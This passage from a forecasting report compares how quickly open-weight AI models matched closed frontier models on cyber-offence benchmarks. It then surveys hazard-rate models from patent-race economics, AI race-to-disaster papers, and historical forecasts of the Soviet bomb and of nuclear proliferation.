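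Epoch AI's October estimate leaves the same doubt. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the release of its weights gives late January to late February, well before Mythos Preview was announced. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote on October 23 that the result matched the top closed models of "6-7 months ago". Counting back from that day gives late March to late April, which includes the date of the announcement.

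An earlier study estimated a similar lag for an older model, GLM-5. It used time estimates from ten security professionals and put the model 5.7 months behind the closed frontier on offensive tasks, according to 4o4-ai, which cites Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI*.

### Open-weight models at whole attacks

A real intruder has to complete many steps that depend on one another. In The Last Ones, which tests this ability, Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. On average it reached only step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. One success may be enough for a criminal who can try ten times, but the average is more informative for a planner who wants to know whether Kimi K3 is as good as Mythos Preview.

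Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a different test, with 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Its success rate over all runs was therefore at most 3/13, or 23%. Epoch AI lists rates of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5 on the same benchmark. If Irregular used the same scenarios throughout, GLM-5.3 was still behind both. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months.

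In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported the first match on whole attacks, using new ranges that AISI had built with stronger security. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest range. Each successful attack by the Chinese model cost about $42.

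Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 148 days after Anthropic introduced Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". The test ranges had no active human defenders, so neither result shows that the models could break into a well-defended network.

The date of the match depends heavily on which of these tests counts:

| What counts as a match | First open-weight model | Days after April 7 |
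|---|---|---|
| One complete run of The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 111 |
| Building exploits as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test | GLM-5.3 | 143 |
| Completing AISI's new ranges about as often as Mythos 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |
| Scoring as high as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench | None by late August | More than 143 |

The last row is a censored observation.

Even 143 days is a short head start, since Landolt and colleagues estimate that it takes 134 days to find a single flaw, ship a patch and get users to install it. Defenders did use the time. Among 21 large organisations that Epoch AI followed, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, though these vulnerabilities had not necessarily been repaired.

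### How the forecasts did

The forecast by Anthropic's deputy security chief gave too late a date by most of these standards. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test about four months before the forecast window opened, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges about two months before it opened. The forecast could still be right on ExploitBench. It would also look more accurate if the 7 to 10 months were counted from April 7, because the window would then open on November 7, three days after Moonshot published its weights.

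The extrapolation from Epoch AI's trend did worse, since it predicted that open-weight models would catch up in the spring of 2027. The crude method of adding AISI's lag to April 7 did best. It gave a range of August 7 to November 7, which contains the publication dates of both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI was still right to issue its warning, because one accurate forecast does not show that lags will stay the same after every jump in capability.

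The slower forecasts may have failed partly because Z.ai didn't need a new base model. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, in which a developer refines a model already trained on a large body of text. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai had the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. The ExploitBench score more than doubled in about two months. According to the model card, hacking ability developed faster than even Z.ai expected.

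Forecasts of harm are harder to score than forecasts of when a rival will match a capability. In early October, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold more than a month earlier and that little had changed. By October 30, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", Lambert largely stood by this view but was "nervous about it". More disclosures can mean that defenders, attackers, or both are catching up. This ambiguity doesn't change the acquisition dates, but it matters to a government deciding how much a few months' delay is worth.

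According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have completed the range that neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro could complete. A lag of 4 to 7 months from December would put an open-weight match between April and July 2027, so the Centre's forecast would still hold if the match came several months later.

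### Four months without a match

By August 7, four months had passed since the announcement of Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model, and it had scored well below the frontier in official tests two weeks earlier. Suppose several forecasters had each expected in April to wait six months on average, until October 7. How much longer should each of them now expect to wait?

A forecaster who knows that the hazard is a constant one sixth per month should still expect to wait six more months, because the exponential distribution is memoryless. Each day without a match makes the expected date one day later, so four months without a match move it from October 7 to February 7.

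A forecaster who assumes the rival needs build time should move the expected date less. If the rival needs exactly four months of preparation and then has a constant hazard of one half per month, the average wait at the start is also six months. This forecaster predicted the first four months of silence, so after them the expected date is still October 7, two months away.

A more gradual version has five exponential steps in a row, each averaging 1.2 months. A rival that hasn't finished after four months has about 2.5 steps left on average. The expected remaining wait is 2.5 × 1.2, or 3.0 months, so the expected date moves one month later, to November 7.

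A forecaster who believes the hazard is constant but doesn't know its value should expect a longer remaining wait after months without a match than at the start. For example, a forecaster who gives equal odds to an average wait of three months and one of nine initially expects to wait six months. After four months without a match, the probability of the slower rate rises to 71% and the expected remaining wait to 7.3 months.

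| Belief about the wait | Chance of no match in four months | Expected remaining wait | Chance of a match in the next three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, known rate | 51% | 6.0 months | 39% |
| Constant hazard, unknown rate | 45% | 7.3 months | 39% |
| Five steps | 76% | 3.0 months | 59% |
| Four-month build, then constant hazard | 100% | 2.0 months | 78% |

Four months without a match is only weak evidence about which forecaster is right, because it is fairly likely under both the known constant hazard and the five steps. Someone who began with even odds between the two should move only to 60% for the five steps. The arrivals of GLM-5.3 after 4.7 months and Kimi K3.1 Pro after 6.9 months don't settle the question either, since both dates are consistent with all four beliefs.

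Assuming a build time can also lead to overconfidence. If a year had passed without a match, the five-step model would predict a remaining wait of only 1.8 months. By then, a sensible forecaster would suspect that the rival had given up or that the task was harder than the model assumed, and would change the model.

In August, forecasters could also see how far rivals had got, but this evidence was misleading too. GLM-5.2 had scored 24% on ExploitBench in June and Kimi K3 32% a month later, while the top US models scored 76%. At eight points a month, rivals would have needed another five and a half months, until about the end of the year, to close the remaining 44 points. GLM-5.3 closed half of that gap within a month. Its announcement on August 14 was more useful to forecasters than any of these calculations because Z.ai also said when it planned to publish the weights.

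## Research races in economics: memoryless discovery and its critics

The forecasters in the last example disagreed about whether four months of work had brought a rival closer to success. Economists have long had the same disagreement about firms racing for a patent. The standard models of around 1980 gave each firm an exponentially distributed discovery time, so past work brought a firm no closer to success. Many later models were attempts to fix this.

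### Spending that buys a hazard rate

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, has several identical firms compete for one prize. Each firm i pays a sum x_i at the start, which buys it an exponential discovery time with hazard rate λ_i. More money buys a higher rate, with diminishing returns beyond some level. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. The probability that firm i has won by time t is

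(λ_i/Λ) × (1 − e^(−Λt)),

where Λ is the sum of all the firms' rates. The second factor is the chance that anyone has succeeded by then. The first is firm i's share of the total rate, and it is the same whether the race ends after a week or after ten years.

Suppose firm A has a discovery rate of 0.6 a year and firm B a rate of 0.3. A wins with probability 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, and the expected wait for the first discovery is 1/0.9, or 1.1 years. There is a 17% chance that neither has succeeded after two years. If so, A's chance of winning is still two thirds, and the expected wait from then is still 1.1 years.

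In Loury's model, a firm chooses its spending x_i to maximise Pλ_i/(Λ + ρ) − x_i, where P is the value of the prize and ρ is the discount rate. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also called *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed one assumption so that firms pay x_i per year, and only until somebody succeeds. If we leave out a fixed cost, the expected profit becomes (Pλ_i − x_i)/(Λ + ρ).

This change reverses one of Loury's main results. The table shows an invented case in which the prize is worth 2, the discount rate is 0.1 a year and each firm's hazard rate is the square root of its spending.

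| Model | Spending per firm, two firms | Spending per firm, three firms | Expected wait, two firms | Expected wait, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loury (one payment) | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.00 years | 0.72 years |
| Lee and Wilde (per year) | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.72 years | 0.41 years |

In Loury's model, firms pay for research up front, so adding a third firm makes the other two spend less because each is less likely to win. In Lee and Wilde's model, firms keep paying until one of them makes the discovery, so a third firm makes the other two spend more because it also shortens the time they have to pay. The first discovery comes sooner in both models. Adding a rival to a forecast should therefore change the other rivals' discovery rates too, lowering them if costs are mostly sunk, like a chip cluster, and raising them if they are mostly running costs, like salaries.

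Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms vary their effort during the race. The amount of knowledge needed for success is exponentially distributed, so each additional unit is equally likely to bring success, however much a firm already has. A firm's hazard rate is therefore proportional to how fast it is acquiring knowledge. In equilibrium, firms speed up as a final deadline approaches, so the hazard rises over time and the time to success is no longer exponentially distributed. Past work still gives no advantage, because two firms making the same effort today have the same hazard, whatever they did before.

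The rising effort in Reinganum's model seems to depend heavily on the model's details. *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford thesis by Vickers (1985), shows that some of her results rely on the unusual assumption that firms discount their costs but not the prize. If firms discount both and the deadline is far away, the model reduces to a special case of Lee and Wilde's much simpler one.

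### A race in which nobody can be ahead

The exponential assumption makes these models easy to solve because there is no need to track how much each firm has learned. In Lee and Wilde's model, the expected profit from staying in the race is the same at every moment before the discovery, so a firm that chose its spending well at the start has no reason to change it.

Reinganum says the exponential distribution is convenient and makes comparison with earlier studies easy, and also defends it as a "diffuse" prior, suitable for people who have no idea how much knowledge success will take. But people who don't know the success rate should lower their estimate of it after a run of failures, as in the mixtures described earlier. Reinganum warns that the equilibrium, in which strategies depend only on time, will not carry over to other distributions.

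The two-firm example shows the drawback of the memoryless assumption. Suppose that after two years without a discovery, B doubles its hazard rate to 0.6. Its chance of winning immediately rises from a third to a half, even though A has worked at twice B's rate for those two years. A newcomer starting that day with a rate of 0.6 would have the same chance of winning as either firm.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, object that a memoryless contest is not really a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead. It follows that no firm can catch up, or fall so far behind that it gives up. A more flexible hazard function does not solve this problem by itself. Reinganum's *Research and Development with a Generalized Hazard Function* uses one, but the hazard still depends only on current investment.

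Real competitors do respond to each other's progress. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, gives the example of the race to sequence the human genome. After the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and worked much faster. By Doraszelski's account, Celera still finished a draft first, in 2000, despite starting as the underdog.

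### Head starts, stages and giving up

The simplest way to relax the memoryless assumption is to let a firm's hazard rise with experience. In the first model of Fudenberg and colleagues, the hazard depends only on how long the firm has been doing research. All firms work at the same pace, and a firm that stops cannot return. If one firm starts earlier and the race is profitable for one firm but not for two, the later firm drops out immediately, however small the head start.

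For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, research costs 45 a year, and each year of experience adds 0.5 to a firm's hazard rate. Ignoring discounting, a firm alone expects a profit of about 20, while two firms that both continue until one wins expect to lose about 6 each. A firm that is one week behind would have a 49.4% chance of winning if both continued, yet it drops out on the first day.

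The argument works backwards from later in the race. The firms' prospects improve as they gain experience, and the one that started first is the first to reach the point where it would expect to break even against an active rival. From then on it will certainly stay, so the other firm has to leave. Both firms can foresee this, and the one that started later saves money by leaving at once.

This result no longer holds if the firm behind can get ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues call this leapfrogging and describe two ways it can happen. In one, the research has two stages, and a firm with less experience may be lucky and complete the first stage before its rival, which may then quit. Depending on the costs and hazard rates, the firm that starts behind may leave immediately, compete for a limited time, or stay unless the leader completes the first stage early enough.

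The other is a delay in observing the rival. In this version, firms can advance one or two steps per period but see each other's progress only afterwards. A firm one step behind sometimes speeds up to draw level before the leader can react, and a firm two or more steps behind gives up. Secrecy about progress keeps followers in the race, because as the delay shrinks to zero, any lead is enough to make the follower drop out.

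Christopher Harris and John Vickers modeled races in which firms make a series of moves in response to each other. In their models without uncertainty, as Vickers describes them, one firm usually gives up once the other is far enough ahead. The lead a firm needs depends partly on the distance left to the finish, and it is smaller if the firm values the prize more, is more patient or does research more efficiently.

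Vickers then adds chance. In one model, the prize goes to the first firm to get a certain number of stages ahead. The firms compete hard while they are close. Once one has a lead, both make much less effort, though neither stops completely, and the leader very probably wins. In another model, the first firm to complete a fixed number of stages wins, and effort is greatest when the firms are close together and near the end.

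In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) find that the leader in a two-stage race works harder than the follower, and that both work harder if the follower catches up. The leader has more to gain from completing its next stage because that stage wins the prize. If the leader needs one more stage, the follower needs two, and each completes stages at a rate of 1 a year, the follower wins 25% of the time. If the leader instead works at a rate of 1.5 a year until the follower catches up, the follower's chance falls to 20%.

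In these models, a firm makes lasting progress only by completing a stage. Within a stage, the hazard still depends only on current effort, so a firm that has worked on its current stage for three years is no closer to completing it than one that began yesterday. If the hazard is constant and the same for every stage, a firm's total time follows the Erlang distribution from the beginning of the report.

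### When knowledge accumulates

Doraszelski lets knowledge build up continuously. In slightly changed notation, a firm's hazard rate is

λ = αu + γz^ψ,

where u is its current effort and z its stock of knowledge. Effort adds to the stock, and part of the stock is lost each year as staff leave or results go out of date. The parameters α and γ measure how much current effort and past effort matter. If γ is zero, the model is memoryless again.

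If α, γ and ψ all equal 1, a leader with a knowledge stock of 0.5 and an effort of 0.1 has a hazard rate of 0.6. A laggard with a stock of 0.1 that makes twice the effort, 0.2, has a rate of only 0.3. If the leader stopped work, its rate would at first fall only to 0.5, whereas in a memoryless race it would fall to zero.

A leader has a reason to ease off if the knowledge it has accumulated can still lead to discovery without further effort. When the hazard rate of discovery rises in proportion to knowledge (ψ = 1), the laggard works harder than the leader and the gap closes. Doraszelski had to solve the model numerically and found this result in every proportional case with a reliable solution, out of 729 tried.

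The leader usually still wins. In one example, the leader starts with one and a half times the knowledge that firms hold in the long run, and the laggard starts with none. The laggard has a 28% chance of winning, compared with 50% in a memoryless race between the same firms. If the discovery comes almost immediately, the chance that the laggard made it is 14%.

The result is much weaker if knowledge has increasing returns, so that each addition raises the hazard by more than the last. With ψ = 2, a laggard with little knowledge may work less than the leader and try to catch up only once it has learned more. The laggard works harder at every combination of knowledge stocks in only 13% of the cases. The gap still always narrows in 68% of them, partly because the leader has more knowledge to lose.

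Doraszelski cites studies of the chemical, computer and disk-drive industries in which firms responded to their rivals' spending or tried harder after falling behind. But Doraszelski also calls the empirical research sparse, and the paper's main result depends on adding past and current effort together. If past knowledge helped only in combination with current work, which seems more realistic for many research programmes, the leader would have more reason to keep working.

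### When second place is worth having

A patent race ends with the first success, but a developer that withholds a capability wants to know what its rivals will do afterwards. A firm that loses the race has little reason to continue. A state that wants a capability for its own use, though, can still get most of the value by coming second, so a large lead is less likely to discourage it. Commey's model of effort allows for this because its actors value access whether or not they are first.

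Some race models give the loser a share of the prize, for instance because it can imitate the winner. Reinganum finds that a larger reward for imitators makes every firm work less. They don't stop entirely, since no firm can be sure a rival will succeed before the deadline. Doraszelski finds that when imitation is free and immediate, the race turns into a waiting game in which both firms invest too little.

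The same reasoning applies to the ways a rival can get an AI capability. In the earlier example, making theft impossible added about three months to a rival's mean wait, with the rival's own research held constant. But a rival that had been counting on theft would probably put more into research once theft was impossible, so the developer would gain less than three months.

### Races for risky technologies

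Recent models of races between states add the danger that the technology itself causes a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives each state one of three levels of technical knowledge. In every period, a state below the top level moves up one level with a fixed probability. As in the multistage patent races, a state can be ahead by a level, but time spent at a level doesn't raise its chance of reaching the next.

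The draft's numerical examples set this probability at 25%, so a state needs four periods on average to gain a level. If one state is at level 2, the other is at level 1 and neither uses the technology yet, the laggard has a 43% chance of catching up before the leader reaches the top level. It can then also overtake the leader.

No state can speed up its learning, so the laggard can only decide whether to use the technology before understanding it well. Using the most powerful version available gives the best chance of winning, but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both sides. Stafford and colleagues measure "enmity" as the harm of losing the race divided by the harm of a disaster.

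If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits unless it catches up, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes the risk while it is behind, and catching up reduces the danger. A hostile rival may therefore settle for a worse substitute than a friendly one would, and so need less time to obtain one it considers adequate.

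The laggard's caution also depends on how dangerous the technology is. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard can be expected to hold back only if using its best version carries a disaster risk above about 17% per attempt. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from just above this level to just below it makes the laggard willing to go ahead, which raises the overall chance of a disaster.

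### A constant hazard of disaster

A constant hazard rate can also describe the arrival of a disaster. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance a technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. Their progress is not random, but the hazard rate governs the timing of an event that permanently wipes out both firms' profits. If the hazard rate is constant, the model is equivalent to one with a hidden danger threshold whose position is exponentially distributed.

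In the discovery race between A and B, the hazard rates of 0.6 and 0.3 add up to 0.9, and if B leaves, the total falls to 0.6. The disaster hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't add up across firms, because it depends only on the most advanced technology. If it is 0.1 a year with one firm racing, it is also 0.1 with two, and it falls to zero only when both have stopped. A firm that stops therefore gives up future profits but makes no one safer unless its rival stops too.

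Whether the rival also stops depends partly on how soon it learns that the other firm has stopped. If firms immediately see each other stop, the technology advances only a limited distance. If they find out very slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. At a constant disaster rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 37% after ten years and less than 1% after fifty.

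When Fudenberg and Koh allow for a rival that may never stop, they assume a constant hazard and exponential profits. They do this to make the game look the same at every stage, much as in the early patent-race models. If each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops, both race until the disaster comes.

Throughout the paper, the hazard never falls as the technology advances, so ten years without a disaster can't make the eleventh look safer. Someone who thought there might be no danger threshold would become less worried with each safe year. The model rules out that belief because it is a mixture with a falling hazard.

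## Nuclear weapons: the Soviet bomb and the spread that did not follow

In a race model, the modeller chooses how fast each rival progresses, but American officials in 1945 had to estimate how soon the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb. The Soviets tested one on August 29, 1949, four years after Hiroshima and years earlier than most officials in Washington expected. In the early 1960s, officials made the opposite mistake and warned of far more nuclear states than ever appeared.

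### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

One of the earliest forecasts was also one of the most accurate. In 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, thought the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. That estimate was a year or two too early counting from 1944, but correct counting from the end of the war.

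General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project that built the American bomb, expected the Soviets to take 20 years to build one. He later gave several other figures, and Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* lists three from the autumn of 1945: 7 to 10 years in September, 5 to 20 in October, and 15 to 20 in November. The hearing record of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) shows that the November figure was for a country working in complete secrecy. Groves thought it would take 5 to 7 years with a great deal of American, British and Swiss help. He agreed with the chairman that this was a guess, but added that the true figure might be 40 or 50 years.

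Scientists mostly expected a shorter wait. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take five years. The chemist Irving Langmuir, who had recently visited the Soviet Union, thought the Russians might do it in three, according to Time's *World War III Preview*. Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer and less accurate estimates.

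The CIA first forecast when the Soviet Union would have a bomb in October 1946, and revised the forecast several times. Its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) told President Truman that a bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 but most probable in mid-1953. The agency last repeated these dates on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet test (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*).

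| Forecaster | When | Expected date of the Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | 1944 | 1947–48 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960–65 |
| Langmuir | Early 1946 | 1949 |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 (mid-1950 at the earliest) |

For some decisions, the disagreement over timing hardly mattered. In September 1945, Acting Secretary of War Patterson told Truman in a memorandum, *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*, that experts expected the US monopoly to last between four and twenty years. He concluded that it would end within twenty years at most, and that the US should therefore try to prevent an arms race. That advice would have been the same for any date in the range, but decisions about military deployments depended more on the date.

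The CIA's expected date for a Soviet bomb moved later almost as fast as time passed. In October 1946, the middle of its range was about five years away, and in July 1948 its most probable date was still five years away. Gordin notes that other forecasters who said "five years" in 1945 said it again in 1947 and 1949. Someone who believed in a known constant hazard would also repeat the same estimate, but these forecasters didn't believe that the expected wait stayed the same however long the Soviets worked. They had little information about Soviet progress and kept repeating a familiar number.

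Planners would have done better with an explicit exponential forecast. With a mean wait of five years from July 1948, the chance of a Soviet bomb by the end of August 1949 is 21%. Even with Groves's twenty years as the mean, the chance of a bomb within the first four years is 18%. An exponential distribution assumes no minimum build time, which is usually a fault, but here it would have kept planners from relying too much on a minimum that was wrong.

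The size of the CIA's error depends on which of its predicted dates one uses. Burr (2009) reports that the agency's director told Congress the error was only "a few months". That is roughly true of the earliest date the CIA thought possible, mid-1950, which its *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* also used for comparison after the Soviet test. The date the CIA thought most probable was wrong by almost four years.

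Forecasters also rarely specified what they meant by having the bomb. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and didn't produce them in quantity until 1953. For an official worried about a large nuclear attack, the CIA's estimate of mid-1953 was therefore fairly good.

### Espionage, uranium and effort

The Soviets had well-placed agents inside the Manhattan Project, but none of these forecasts explicitly allowed for them. Groves knew more than anyone about the spying but, according to Gordin, seems not to have considered it. In 1950, CIA analysts still believed the Soviets had gained nothing from it.

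Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, they would presumably have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, still before the CIA's most probable date and about ten years before the earliest date Groves gave the Senate. Espionage therefore explains only part of the error in these forecasts. The Soviets also had an official American account of the project, published in 1945, and they knew that a bomb would work. Groves told the senators that if the Americans had to start again with no plants but with what they now knew, they could do in two years what had taken them almost three.

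The forecasters misjudged uranium more. In a secret letter of December 1945, Groves (1945) reported that the US and its partners controlled 97% of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. He called Soviet ores far inferior and doubted that the Soviets could use them without completely disregarding costs, which Stalin was willing to do. Groves also estimated that Russia and Argentina held 65% of the large low-grade deposits that countries might develop after ten years or more if cost were no object.

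CIA analysts had evidence that the Soviets were processing far more uranium than their known reserves allowed. In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The US produced three to five tons of calcium a year. Distilled calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and Steury writes that such a quantity could have had no other purpose. Each month's shipment was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal.

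The analysts trusted prewar geological surveys instead, and concluded that the Soviets didn't have the ore for such a large project. By July 1948, the CIA had raised its estimate of Soviet reserves. It then increased the number of bombs it expected by 1955 but left its predicted date for the first one unchanged.

Much of the ore came from territory the Soviets had only recently begun to control. A State Department note on the joint intelligence estimate of July 1949 put Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, with more than four fifths coming from outside the country, mostly Saxony and Czechoslovakia. Gordin thinks the uranium shortage did slow the Soviets considerably. The forecasters were right that uranium was a bottleneck but overestimated how long it would last.

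They also paid too much attention to routes the Soviets didn't need. *Industrial Hubris* (Houghton, 2014) describes what American industrialists told Groves and other officials in mid-1945. The president of DuPont thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant, assuming they had the basic plans. A vice president of Union Carbide thought a gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would take them at least ten.

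The Americans had built both, but a first bomb needed only one, and the Soviets used plutonium. How long they took depended on the fastest route, as it does with the channels in Commey's model. DuPont's estimate was close, and the spies made its assumption about plans partly true. Houghton argues that Groves went wrong by expecting the Soviets to do everything the American way.

The analysts made a similar mistake about reactors. In July 1949 they had firm evidence that the Soviets were producing heavy water, and calculated that this route alone could not produce a bomb before mid-1951. They had no information about Soviet reactor-grade graphite, which can also be used to make plutonium, but they did not rule it out. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, had told Stalin in 1946 that they were using graphite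 because it was faster. Analysts who know about only some of a rival's routes to a capability will tend to overestimate how long the rival will take to obtain it.

Stalin's level of effort was the hardest thing to predict. In November 1945, Groves said he had no information that any other country was pursuing the bomb with anything like American vigour. Stalin then directed the economy towards building one, at the expense of an impoverished population, and took industrial equipment from Central and Eastern Europe. Gordin considers this the main thing Groves and the others had not counted on. In terms of Commey's effort model, they had estimated Soviet productivity but badly underestimated how much the Soviet Union valued the bomb.

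The US might easily have missed the test too. The Soviets kept it secret, and the Americans found out because a weather plane with special filters collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific on September 3. Burr notes that this surveillance had been routine only since that spring. A record can therefore show no acquisition because nobody noticed it, and an AI model may be harder to detect because it produces no fallout.

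### Kennedy's warning and the count since

Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 and France in 1960. During the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy said that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. On March 21, 1963, as president, he told reporters that unless efforts to control the weapons succeeded, there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He was trying to win support for a ban on nuclear tests.

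Six more states have built nuclear weapons since then. China tested one in 1964, and Israel probably had its first by 1967, though it has never confirmed this. India tested a device in 1974. South Africa built six bombs, starting around 1979, and later dismantled them. Pakistan could build a weapon by the late 1980s and tested several in 1998. North Korea first tested one in 2006. In total, ten states have built nuclear weapons and nine have them now. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 but gave them up.

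### A constant rate from the first acquisitions

To test whether a constant hazard could have predicted this in 1963, suppose that 20 states were capable of building a bomb, the upper figure in Kennedy's warning. Four had done so, leaving 16. For simplicity, suppose also that all of them could have started in August 1945, although Germany and Japan, for example, were then under occupation.

One estimate of the rate uses only the three states that followed the US. The Soviet Union took 4.1 years, Britain 7.2 and France 14.5, for a mean of 8.6 years and a hazard rate of 0.116 a year. This estimate leaves out the 16 states that had not acquired a bomb, which are censored observations.

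Including them requires a different formula. Under a constant hazard λ, a state that acquires the bomb at time t contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood of the data, and a state that still lacks it contributes e^(−λt). With d acquisitions and a total of E years spent without the bomb, the product is

λᵈe^(−λE),

which is largest at λ = d/E. By March 1963, the 16 states had each gone 17.6 years without a bomb. Adding the 25.8 years that the other three had needed gives E = 308 years, so the rate is 3/308, or just under 0.01 a year. This is about a twelfth of the first estimate.

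The table applies both rates to the 16 remaining states and adds the original four.

| States that have built the bomb | End of 1970 | End of 1975 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's warning | 10 | 15–20 | – |
| Rate from the three successes only | 13.5 | 16.4 | 20 |
| Rate including the 16 other states | 5.2 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Actual number | 6 | 7 | 10 |

The rate based only on successes gives a number for 1975 that is within Kennedy's range and more than twice the true one. Kennedy's figures probably came from officials' judgements about particular countries, but the resemblance suggests how such judgements can go wrong. Officials can look at how long the successful states took and assume that every other capable state will also succeed in about that time.

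The lower rate comes close to the actual totals, but this is partly luck, because three acquisitions are too few to estimate a rate well. The 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.028 a year, which implies between 2 and 13 new nuclear states by 2026. The model also gives every state the same chance of building a bomb. Pakistan and North Korea would hardly have appeared on a list of the 20 most capable states in 1963. Without them, only four of the 16 built a bomb, whereas the model predicts 7.4.

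A constant rate for the whole world does much worse. This approach models the time between one country's first test and the next, as Wikiversity's *Forecasting nuclear proliferation* does. It leaves out Israel and South Africa, which have never confirmed a test. Four countries followed the US in the first 19 years, one every 4.8 years on average. At that pace, about 13 more would have tested a bomb since China did in 1964, but only three have, the last twenty years ago.

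### Models that let the hazard vary

Political scientists later tried to estimate how the hazard depends on a state's circumstances. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path to the bomb into exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. Their data cover 154 countries from 1945 to 2000. Hazard models of this kind commonly take the form

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

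Here λ₀(t) is a baseline hazard that may change over time, each x describes a circumstance of state i in that year, and each β measures the effect of that circumstance. As an invented example, if the β for having a military rival were 0.7, having a rival would roughly double the hazard, because e^0.7 is about 2. States that never built a bomb stay in the data as censored observations, as in the calculation above.

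Singh and Way's analysis included national income, industrial capacity, military rivalries and disputes, alliances with a great power, democracy and openness to trade. They found a higher hazard for states with more industry and more threatening neighbours, and a lower hazard for states with a great-power protector or close ties to the world economy. Income raised the hazard among poor countries but not among rich ones. So the hazard for a country that grows steadily richer would not stay constant, even if its neighbours never changed.

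Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, treat having a weapons programme and possessing weapons as two stages, since a state normally needs a programme before it can get weapons. They used factors such as uranium deposits, trained specialists and electricity production to measure each state's latent ability to make a bomb. Their 2007 article looks at each state year by year, so a state that never started a programme contributes many years of data with no programme.

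Jo and Gartzke found that security concerns and technical ability help explain which states start a nuclear weapons programme. Security concerns, economic capacity and domestic politics help explain which of them end up with weapons. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, were less likely to start a programme, but the treaty had no visible effect on proliferation worldwide. The lower likelihood among members may exaggerate the treaty's influence, because states that don't want nuclear weapons have the least reason to refuse to sign.

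These models rest on very few acquisitions. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about ten events per explanatory variable, and only ten states have built the bomb. Explaining the start of programmes is somewhat easier because there have been more of them, but historians disagree about when many began and ended. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan raised this problem in 2009 in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, and also criticised how researchers had handled missing data. Data are often missing for the closed, isolated states that cause the most concern.

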